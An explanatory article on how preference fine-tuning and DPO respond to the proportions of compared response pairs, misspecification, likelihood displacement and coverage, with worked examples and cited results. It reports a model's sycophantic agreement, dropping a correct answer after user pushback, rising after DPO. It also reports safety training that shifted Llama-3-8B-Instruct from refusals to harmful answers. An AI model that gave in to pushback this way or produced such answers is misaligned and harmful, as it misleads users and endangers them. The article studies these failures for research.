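# How the proportions of compared response pairs steer what preference fine-tuning learns

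## How compared pairs become a fine-tuned model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one, and adjust the model so that preferred responses gain probability relative to rejected ones. Some responses may appear in thousands of comparisons and others in none. The pair proportions are the shares of all comparisons that go to each possible pair of responses, regardless of which response is preferred. These proportions can influence the trained model separately from the labels.

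### Generating, pairing and labelling

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-known early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 compared pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Most of the responses came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models that had also had preference training. The labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Because they sometimes disagreed, it is natural to treat a single label as a random draw and to reason about how often labelers prefer one response to another.

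In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe a simpler procedure, in which a person chooses between two responses drawn from the reference policy for each prompt. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the reference policy is the model before preference fine-tuning. They add that practitioners would often rather reuse a public dataset, in which case both the responses and the pair proportions come from someone else's model.

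Two recent open pipelines use no human labelers at this stage. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from about 260,000 pairs, which Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) break down by origin in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In 125,000 of them, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and the label depended only on which model wrote the response. For another 125,000, a judge model, GPT-4.1, picked the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. The developers built the judged pairs to have a large quality gap between the two responses, according to their report, *Olmo 3* (2025). For Tülu 3, an earlier pipeline from the same institute, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22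 models and the top-rated answer became the preferred one, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). That rule never pairs two middling answers to the same prompt.

### Scores behind the labels

The standard methods assume that every response has a hidden score, the true reward, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often each response wins. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

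P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and A wins about 73% of comparisons. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same percentage, because only the difference matters.

Inverting the formula gives the reward difference as the log odds of winning, so a 73% win rate means a difference of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Log odds therefore add along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the difference between A and C must be about 2, which means A must beat C about 88% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern.

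The "true reward" need not match human judgments of quality. In half of Olmo 3's data, the label was determined by which model wrote each response. Blank and colleagues point out that the reward that best explains these labels is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the stronger model and its probability under the weaker one. A high score means the text is typical of Qwen3-32B and untypical of Qwen3-0.6B.

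### Two-stage RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its two-stage form, first estimates the rewards and then trains the policy against the estimates. The first stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. For a preference pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. When the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss is about 0.31. When it scores the winner one point below, the loss is about 1.31.

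In the second stage, the developers adjust the policy π to maximise

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that were rare under π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having one: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses in its training data, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring response. Ouyang and colleagues carried out this stage with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm under which the policy repeatedly generates responses, receives scores for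 them from the reward model, and shifts towards those that scored well.

### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from a known fact. If the policy is free to assign any probability to any response, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

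where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The term with Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

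The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Substituting it into the reward model's loss leaves an expression in which the policy is the only unknown, the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

The implicit reward of response y is r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Training on the DPO loss is the same as fitting a reward model, except that the reward is computed from the policy being trained.

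If two responses again have rewards 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73% with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5 and 62% with β = 2. The implicit reward difference is 1 in all three cases, so the predicted win rate is always 73%. β affects how far the policy moves from the reference for a given reward, but not the reward it encodes.

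All of this depends on the opening condition that the policy can assign any probability to any response. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) starts from the observation that real language models do not meet this condition.

### Which pairs, and which response wins

Building a preference dataset involves two separate choices. Someone decides which responses to compare and how often, and then a labeler, a judge model or a rule determines which response wins. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in that order, starting with a dataset of unlabelled pairs and then adding the labels.

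Blank and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the labels, keeping the texts and the pair proportions the same. They measured sycophantic agreement, the rate at which a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer once the user objects. The rate was 35% when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on pairs with Qwen3-32B's responses as the preferred ones, and 0.6% when they swapped preferred and rejected in every pair. An experiment on pair proportions has to change how often the pairs occur while holding fixed the rate at which each response beats each of the others.

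In practice the two choices overlap. Tülu 3's rule uses the ratings to determine which pairs are formed. When both responses are drawn independently from one model, its sampling probabilities set the proportions without anyone choosing them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the frequency of a pair as the product of the two responses' sampling probabilities. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If draws of two identical responses are left out, comparisons of A with B make up 67% of the data, A with C 22%, and B with C 11%. A full ranking, as used for InstructGPT, instead gives every pair among the ranked responses exactly one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so that a prompt with 36 comparisons counted no more than a prompt with 6.

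The two choices separate cleanly once identical comparisons are grouped in the DPO loss. Let n(A,B) be the number of times the dataset compares A with B, p(A,B) the fraction of those comparisons that A wins, and q(A,B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) the win rate that the policy's implicit reward predicts. The total loss is

−Σ n(A,B) · [ p(A,B) log q(A,B) + (1 − p(A,B)) log(1 − q(A,B)) ]

with one term for each distinct pair, and with a further sum over prompts when there are several. Gopalan and colleagues use this form, treating the counts n as fixed in advance and the wins as random. With unlimited data, p becomes the true preference rate. The labels enter only through p, and the decision about what to compare enters only through n. Dividing the whole sum by the total number of comparisons turns the counts into pair proportions and leaves the best policy where it was.

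The loss for any one pair is smallest when the predicted win rate q equals the actual rate p. Its slope with respect to the implicit reward difference is n · (q − p), the number of comparisons times the prediction error. A pair with 900 comparisons and an error of 0.05 therefore weighs as much in the fit as a pair with 100 comparisons and an error of 0.45. If some setting of the model's parameters brings every error to zero, the counts don't affect the optimum. Otherwise, the errors have to balance against one another with the counts as weights, which Gopalan and colleagues prove by describing DPO as a weighted projection.

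### Misspecification

A model is misspecified when no parameter setting lets it represent the true reward or the true preference rates. If some setting does, the problem is realizable. Neither more data nor a better optimiser removes misspecification. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model may be unable to express the true reward, and the policy network may be unable to express the best policy. Shi and colleagues treat these two kinds of misspecification separately. Their example of unequal capacity is InstructGPT, which has a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. In DPO, a single network has to represent both the reward and the policy.

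Misspecification can arise when the policy class, the set of all policies a network can express, has too few degrees of freedom. Even billions of parameters are few compared with the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size in the Olmo models, allows 10⁵⁰ different strings of only ten tokens. A policy free to assign any probability to any response would need a separate parameter for each string, and a new set of parameters for each prompt. A real network has perhaps 10¹⁰ parameters and uses the same ones for all prompts and responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others.

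Several findings show how closely a model's outputs depend on one another. In standard language models, the scores of all possible next tokens come from a hidden vector with far fewer coordinates than there are tokens, a constraint called the softmax bottleneck. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern over longer texts. They arranged next-token scores in a matrix, with prompts as rows and possible continuations as columns, and found that a matrix of much lower rank approximates it well for a wide range of models. They could also generate a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures the capacity of GPT-family models directly, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest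 model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, stores less than 700 megabytes.

Fine-tuning gives more evidence of these ties. Blank and colleagues searched Olmo 3's preference data and found only 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, none of which involved sycophantic agreement. Yet the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 12% to 32% when the model was trained on that data with DPO, so comparisons between some texts had changed the probabilities of quite different ones.

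None of this proves that a given training run is misspecified on the pairs in its own dataset. The low-rank pattern is approximate, and Gopalan and colleagues note that parameters typically far outnumber training pairs. A large network may be able to match the preference rates on every pair it trains on, even if no setting of its parameters matches the true reward across all responses.

The other source lies in the preferences, and it would affect even a policy with unlimited freedom. A population may have win rates that no single set of scores reproduces. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models cannot in general be written as one Bradley-Terry model. Suppose all users give response A a reward of 4 and response C a reward of 0, while half of them give B a reward of 4 and the other half give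 it 0. Each user follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the pooled data, A beats B 74% of the time, B beats C 74% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the two rates of 74% imply that A should beat C only 89% of the time, so no scores for A, B and C fit all three rates.

In general, win rates fit an exact Bradley-Terry reward if and only if their log odds sum to zero around every cycle of responses (*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). In the example, the cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.05 + 1.05 − 4, or about −1.9, so no reward fits exactly, although the majority preferences still have a consistent order. Sometimes the majority preferences have no consistent order, because one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025)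 proves that these Condorcet cycles are the only case in which no reward can reproduce the order of majority preferences.

### Three effects of pair proportions

Pair proportions can change the learned policy even with unlimited data. Two teams could use the same responses and population of labelers, compare every pair infinitely often, and still learn different policies because they divided their comparisons among the pairs differently. Misspecification makes this possible. For a policy that can assign any probabilities, Chen and colleagues prove that DPO gives the same answer under every sampling scheme that reaches all responses if and only if the win rates are exactly Bradley-Terry.

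Proportions can also leave the ranking of some responses undetermined. Suppose a dataset compares A with B, and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the rewards of both C and D changes no term of the loss, so the labels don't determine whether C is better than A. The trained network still assigns C a probability, but it comes from the reference policy and the shared parameters. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the compared responses include those the trained policy may produce.

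The proportions may instead change only the statistical noise. When the problem is realizable and chains of comparisons link all the responses, unlimited data leads to the same policy however the comparisons are divided among pairs. With finite data, some reward differences are estimated more precisely than others. For two responses whose true reward difference is 1, a hundred comparisons give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.23, and ten thousand reduce it to about 0.02. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a 2020 procedure that can score N competitors with on the order of N log³ N comparisons, far fewer than the roughly N²/2 possible pairs when N is large. It also warns that such results do not carry over directly to language models, where a single network has to score every response to every prompt.

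## Three responses and one adjustable parameter: how learning reverses

DPO can make the best response less likely even with unlimited accurate labels. Gopalan and colleagues proved this in October 2025 with an example that has one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. The best response wins most of its comparisons with each of the other two, yet training can raise or lower its probability, depending on how often each pair is compared. The example applies a more general theorem about which reward DPO selects when the policy cannot represent the true one.

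### DPO as a weighted projection

With p again the true rate at which response A beats response B, and q the rate that the policy predicts, each comparison of the two adds an average DPO loss of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The proof splits this loss into a part that training can change and a part that it cannot. The first part is the KL divergence between the two win rates:

d(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

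This is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For a true rate of 73% and a predicted rate of 50%, it is about 0.11.

Subtracting d(p‖q) from the loss leaves

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is the entropy of the label, a measure of how unpredictable the labelers' choices are for this pair. It is zero if A always wins and largest if A wins half the time. The predicted rate q does not appear in it. Multiplying by the number of comparisons n and adding up over pairs gives

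total loss = Σ n · d(p‖q) + Σ n · H(p)

The second sum is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest loss is the one that minimizes Σ n · d(p‖q).

Each policy has an implicit reward, so the policies a network can express correspond to a set of representable rewards. DPO picks the reward in this set whose predicted win rates have the smallest count-weighted divergence from the true ones. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a surface. The counts determine how distance is measured, so changing them can change which representable reward is nearest. The same algebra holds for a finite dataset, with the observed share of wins in place of p.

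If the true reward is representable, some policy makes this sum zero whatever the counts, and any error on a compared pair makes it positive. The pair proportions therefore don't affect which policy minimizes the sum, as long as every pair is compared at least once.

If the true reward is not representable, the counts usually affect which policy has the lowest sum. But if the predicted rate for a pair is the same at every parameter setting, that pair's count doesn't affect which policy has the lowest sum, even if the prediction is wrong.

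### Misspecified likelihoods in statistics

The DPO loss is a negative log-likelihood, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Classical results assume that some parameter setting is true. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that without this assumption the estimate still converges, as data accumulate, to the setting closest to the truth in KL divergence, which may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with the first studies of convergence under misspecification, in the 1960s. Gopalan and colleagues cite the 1982 paper for the general point that misspecified estimates can depend on the input data distribution.

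DPO models the label given the pair, but not how the pairs are chosen. Statisticians call this a conditional likelihood. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extended White's results to that case.

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why the distribution of the inputs matters. Suppose that y = x², with no noise. If the x values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3. If they are spread evenly between −2 and −1, it has a slope of −3. The data come from the same curve in both cases, but y appears to rise with x in the first and fall in the second. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove that the fitted slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. They point out that two studies with the same variables and model can therefore report different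 slopes without contradicting each other.

In a second paper, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), Buja, Berk and colleagues used this dependence to define a well-specified estimate as one that does not depend on where the inputs were sampled. In preference training the inputs are pairs of responses, so changing the proportions of pairs would not change a well-specified estimate. The definition suggests a test, which is to reweight the data by input and see whether the estimate changes. They tried this on a regression of homeless counts in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents appeared negative when they gave more weight to tracts with low percentages, and positive when they gave more weight to tracts with high ones. A developer could run a similar test on a preference dataset by training twice on the same labels with different weights on the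 pairs.

### The three-response example

Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 2 beats response 1 in 73% of comparisons and response 3 in 88%, and response 1 beats response 3 in 73%.

The policy gives the three responses probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

where θ is the only parameter. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. A positive θ raises response 1 and lowers response 2, and a negative θ does the opposite. Response 3 always lies between the other two. The policy can therefore rank the responses 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1, but it can never produce the true order of 2, 1, 3.

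In a simple example, a question has three answers: the short one is the best, the long one is second and the medium one is the worst. The model can only shift towards longer or shorter answers. If labelers mostly compare the long answer with the medium one, they will usually prefer the long one, and the model will shift towards longer answers. This makes the short answer less likely, although none of those comparisons involved it.

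With α = βθ, the implicit rewards of the three responses are

(α, −α, 0)

plus a constant that is the same for all three and so has no effect on predicted win rates. Gopalan and colleagues obtain this form from a linear approximation that is accurate when β is large. For this particular policy the formula holds exactly at any β, so their conclusion about the direction of learning does not need a large one.

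The implicit reward differences are 2α between responses 1 and 2, −α between responses 2 and 3, and α between responses 1 and 3. Let w12, w23 and w13 be the shares of comparisons that go to each pair. Each pair contributes to the slope of the loss its share times its prediction error, multiplied by the rate at which its reward difference changes with α, which is 2, −1 and 1 for the three pairs. At the minimum the terms sum to zero:

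2w12(σ(2α) − σ(−1)) + w23(σ(2) − σ(−α)) + w13(σ(α) − σ(1)) = 0

All three terms increase with α, so there is exactly one solution.

Fitting each pair separately shows how much the pairs conflict. Comparing only responses 1 and 2 gives α = −0.5, because 2α must equal −1. Comparing only responses 2 and 3 gives α = −2, and comparing only responses 1 and 3 gives α = 1. Any mixture of these comparisons gives a value between −2 and 1. If the true reward were representable, all three values would be the same.

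The table below gives the solutions for several sets of shares, with β = 1. Expected reward is the average true reward of a response drawn from the policy.

| Shares of pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | α | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 |
| Equal | −0.426 | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.167 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | −0.220 | 26.3% | 40.9% | 32.8% | 1.081 |
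| 17.7%, 17.7%, 64.6% | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | +0.314 | 44.2% | 23.6% | 32.3% | 0.913 |
| 8.3%, 8.3%, 83.3% | +0.401 | 47.2% | 21.2% | 31.6% | 0.896 |

The second and last rows correspond to simulations by Gopalan and colleagues. With 10 comparisons of each pair, they report θ = −0.43 and an expected reward of 1.17. With 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, they report θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895. Independently solving the condition reproduces both results to within rounding. The other trained rows are new calculations from the same condition.

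With equal shares, DPO raises the probability of the best response from 33% to 48%. It wrongly ranks response 3 above response 1, but this is the mistake that adds least to the loss when all pairs count equally. With 80% of comparisons on pair 1–3, the same mistake would add too much to the loss, so DPO ranks response 1 above response 3, matching the labels, and gets both of the other pairs wrong.

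In the 80% case, a smaller error on the most common pair balances much larger errors on the other two. The policy predicts that response 1 beats response 3 in 58% of comparisons, 15 percentage points too low. It underestimates the best response's win rate by 38 points against response 1 and by 46 points against response 3, but each of these pairs makes up only a tenth of the comparisons.

The theorem gives another way to see the change. DPO learns one policy from equal shares and another from the 10/10/80 split. When the pairs are weighted equally, the policies' average divergences from the true win rates are 0.14 and 0.27, so the first fits better. Changing only the weights, to 10%, 10% and 80%, makes the averages 0.20 and 0.12, so the second fits better.

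### Where the direction flips

The best response gains probability when α is negative and loses it when α is positive. Setting α to zero in the condition above gives the point at which DPO leaves the policy where it started. The best response loses probability whenever

w13 > 2w12 + 1.65w23

If the other two pairs have equal shares, the threshold is 64.6% of comparisons. It changes little if their shares are unequal, to 62.2% with no comparisons of responses 1 and 2 and 66.7% with none of responses 2 and 3. Gopalan and colleagues describe the reversal for counts in which pair 1–3 dominates and note that there may be no movement at all for some proportions, but they do not calculate a threshold. Shi and colleagues had earlier constructed a case in which DPO never leaves the reference policy, which Gopalan and colleagues say relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward.

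Since θ = α/β, β affects the size of the change but not its direction. With β = 0.1, the best response has a probability of 98.6% under equal shares and 0.2% under the 10/10/80 split, where response 1 has almost 96%. With β = 10, both policies stay close to uniform.

Expected reward falls below its starting value of 1 for every positive θ. The KL penalty is zero before training and positive afterwards, so the full objective that DPO is meant to maximise falls as well. Two-stage RLHF with an accurately learned reward would have raised the expected reward here.

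If the developers drew both responses from the example's uniform reference policy, the three pairs would appear equally often and training would lead to the right result. The 80% case requires pairs from another source, such as a reused dataset or a selection rule that favours certain contrasts.

Drawing pairs from the model's own responses does not always prevent the reversal, because the reference policy may rarely produce the best response. Suppose it produces response 2, the best one, with probability 5% and each of the others with probability 47.5%, and suppose θ tilts these probabilities by the same three factors as before. Then 83% of the sampled comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and training with β = 1 reduces the probability of the best response from 5% to 2.8%. When the other two responses are equally likely, this reversal occurs whenever the best response starts below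 about 12%. Expected reward still rises in this example, from 0.575 to 0.634, because most of the probability that response 1 gains comes from the worst response. The best response can therefore become less likely without average reward falling. Both fall in the original example partly because its reference policy is uniform.

Common training measurements such as accuracy might not reveal the problem. Accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the 10/10/80 example, the reversed policy scores 62%, while any policy in the family that ranks the best response first scores 38%. Held-out data with the same pair proportions would give the same scores. On a test set with equal proportions, the reversed policy would score 37% and the policies that rank the best response first would score 63%. Based on these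 accuracy figures, which are also new calculations, a test set probably should not simply copy the proportions of the training set.

### The assumptions and large models

Gopalan and colleagues chose favourable conditions in almost every respect. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with one true reward and no careless or dishonest labelers. Every pair, including the rare ones, has unlimited comparisons. The training procedure finds the exact minimum of the loss. The reference policy gives every response the same probability, so none is missing from the start. These conditions rule out scarce data, noisy labels and a poor optimiser as causes of the reversal, which leaves the interaction between the pair proportions and a policy with too little freedom.

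The policy has only one parameter, which can't fit both of the independent reward differences among three responses. A second parameter that moved response 3 separately would let the policy represent the true reward. DPO would then learn the same policy from equal shares, the 10/10/80 split or any other split that includes all three pairs. In a model with billions of parameters, any such conflict is more likely to involve many prompts and responses than three responses to one prompt.

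The weighted-projection theorem covers such models too, since it holds for any set of policies. It shows that DPO's errors are weighted by the counts, but not how large the errors are in a given network. A model that almost fits the true reward could be sensitive to proportions in principle but change very little in practice. Buja and colleagues take a similar view of statistical models in general, treating exact specification as an ideal and asking how far a model departs from it. The three-response example proves that a complete reversal is possible, but doesn't establish how often one happens in a large language model.

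Gopalan and colleagues' experiments on language models don't supply that estimate either, because they compare training algorithms on existing datasets and don't vary the pair proportions while holding the win rates fixed. In a talk on an early version of the work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) said that there is in general no way to predict whether a given set of preference data will lead to a good or a bad outcome. In the example, a short inequality predicts the outcome, but only because the true rewards are known and the policy's limits are simple enough to write down, neither of which is true for developers of a real model.

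Changing the loss function may not be enough. In the simulation with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, Gopalan and colleagues also tried IPO, a DPO variant with a squared-error loss. It moved in the same wrong direction as DPO but less far, to θ = 0.10, with an expected reward of 0.969. With equal counts, it moved to θ = −0.10 and the reward rose to 1.03. Their own modification, AuxDPO, moved in the right direction in both simulations.

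### Likelihood displacement

DPO has another, better-known failure in which preferred responses lose probability. The loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of the two responses, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. If the preferred response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the preferred response becomes five times as likely as the rejected one, and the loss falls. The 14 percentage points that the two responses lost go to responses outside the pair.

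Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as training that reduces both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and responses of one token each. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to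 prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Most of the notable gains there were for harmless variants of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case. Across all runs, the probability of the preferred answer fell by at least 0.21.

Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model, which scores each possible token by comparing the model's hidden vector with a vector for that token. DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may match some third token better than it matches the preferred one. That third token then gains the most, and because probabilities must sum to 1, the preferred token can become less likely. This would explain the "No" and "Never" case, where subtracting one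 negative answer's vector from the other's left a direction that favoured "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues calculate a similarity score from the hidden vectors the model produces when processing each response. They add up the vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with a high score contributed most to displacement in the datasets they studied.

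Training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred responses directly. The filter changes which pairs the model learns from without changing the labels on the remaining pairs, but it targets similar responses rather than a conflict between frequent and rare comparisons.

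Displacement also occurs outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on held-out pairs and found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses had fallen sharply.

Gopalan and colleagues describe the reversal in the three-response example as more extreme than displacement. In displacement, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses still moves in the intended direction, whereas in the 10/10/80 case the gap between responses 2 and 1 moves the wrong way, with the better response falling and the worse one rising.

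The causes also differ. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with a single pair, where there are no proportions to vary. Their theoretical analysis treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, so limited capacity is not needed to explain displacement. They study the path that gradient-based training takes. The reversal requires several pairs whose win rates the policy cannot all fit at once. It is a property of the loss's minimum and does not depend on which algorithm finds that minimum.

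The best response can become less likely without displacement across the dataset, as Razin and colleagues define it. In the 10/10/80 example, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 24% during training, but the average log probability of the preferred responses rises by 0.11 because response 1 wins most of the comparisons and becomes more likely.

A remedy for displacement may therefore not prevent the reversal. DPOP, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty that encourages higher probabilities for preferred responses. In the simulation with 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, DPOP moved θ to 0.10, only a quarter as far as DPO did, but it still lowered the best response's probability from 33% to 30%.

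## Which responses appear at all: coverage

In the three-response example, the dataset includes every pair and only their proportions vary. Real datasets leave out almost all possible responses, so training can raise the probability of text that no labeler has compared with anything. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed this problem using coverage, a concept from reinforcement learning. They proved that DPO needs stronger coverage than two-stage RLHF, and much of the later theory builds on their argument.

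### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy π₀, which makes π₀ the data distribution as well. Global coverage holds with constant C if

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π in the class, every prompt x and every response y. If the pairs come from another source, its distribution replaces π₀ in the denominator.

This condition is very hard for a language model to meet. At least one of N possible responses must have a reference probability of 1/N or less. If the class includes, for every response, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on that response, C must be about N or larger. For strings of ten tokens, N is already around 10⁵⁰.

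Local coverage limits the same ratio only for policies near the reference policy. For a KL budget ε, it requires

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ C_ε  for every π with average KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε

where the average is over prompts. C_ε is never larger than C, but it can still be enormous, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose a policy raises one response from a probability of one in ten billion to 10% and scales the others down in proportion. The ratio for that response is a billion, yet the KL divergence is only about 2.

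### Why DPO needs global coverage

The counterexample for DPO has three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces only A and B, so labelers never see C. As in likelihood displacement, A and B can both become less likely without raising the DPO loss, and the probability they lose goes to C.

In the construction by Song and colleagues, the implicit rewards of A and B are both lower than under the optimal policy by the same small amount s. This multiplies both probabilities by exp(−s/β). With s = 0.1 and β = 0.1, A and B keep 37% of their probability and C receives the other 63%. The policy still predicts exactly the right win rate for A against B. But C could be a terrible response, and because the reference policy never produces it, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite. IPO has the same problem, even when the policy exactly minimises the IPO loss.

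Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue something similar, less formally, in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They say that the DPO loss fixes probability ratios among the compared responses and leaves the policy arbitrary for other responses.

Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO would ever return the policy in the counterexample. That policy minimises the loss with unlimited data, but so do many others, including the optimal one. The policy that training reaches depends on the starting point and the shared parameters. The infinite KL divergence is also a limiting case, since a standard language model gives every string a nonzero probability.

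Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO, provided its implicit reward is accurate on the data. If e is the mean squared error of that reward over responses from π₀, which the data come from, the policy's KL-penalised objective falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C√e, where C is the coverage constant. The proof bounds the shortfall by the error in reward differences between responses from the optimal policy and responses from the trained one, then uses C to convert this into the error on responses from π₀.

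### KL control on the policy's own responses

Two-stage RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts to produce a response C that is not in the dataset, C appears in those samples and the penalty rises. DPO computes log ratios only for responses in the dataset, so its loss has no term for C.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The optimised policy then has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy, and local coverage within that distance is enough. The bound on the shortfall has the same form as before, with the constant C_ε in place of C. This bound can still be very loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a response can become up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference policy.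 The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving towards response C but provides no information about how good that response is.

Song and colleagues used this analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It adds a KL penalty to the usual DPO loss and estimates that penalty from fresh responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels or reward model.

HyPO was tested on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and each experiment was run three times. It was also used to fine-tune the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the resulting model was scored on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

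| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B: win rate judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B: KL from the reference policy | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8B: win rate judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
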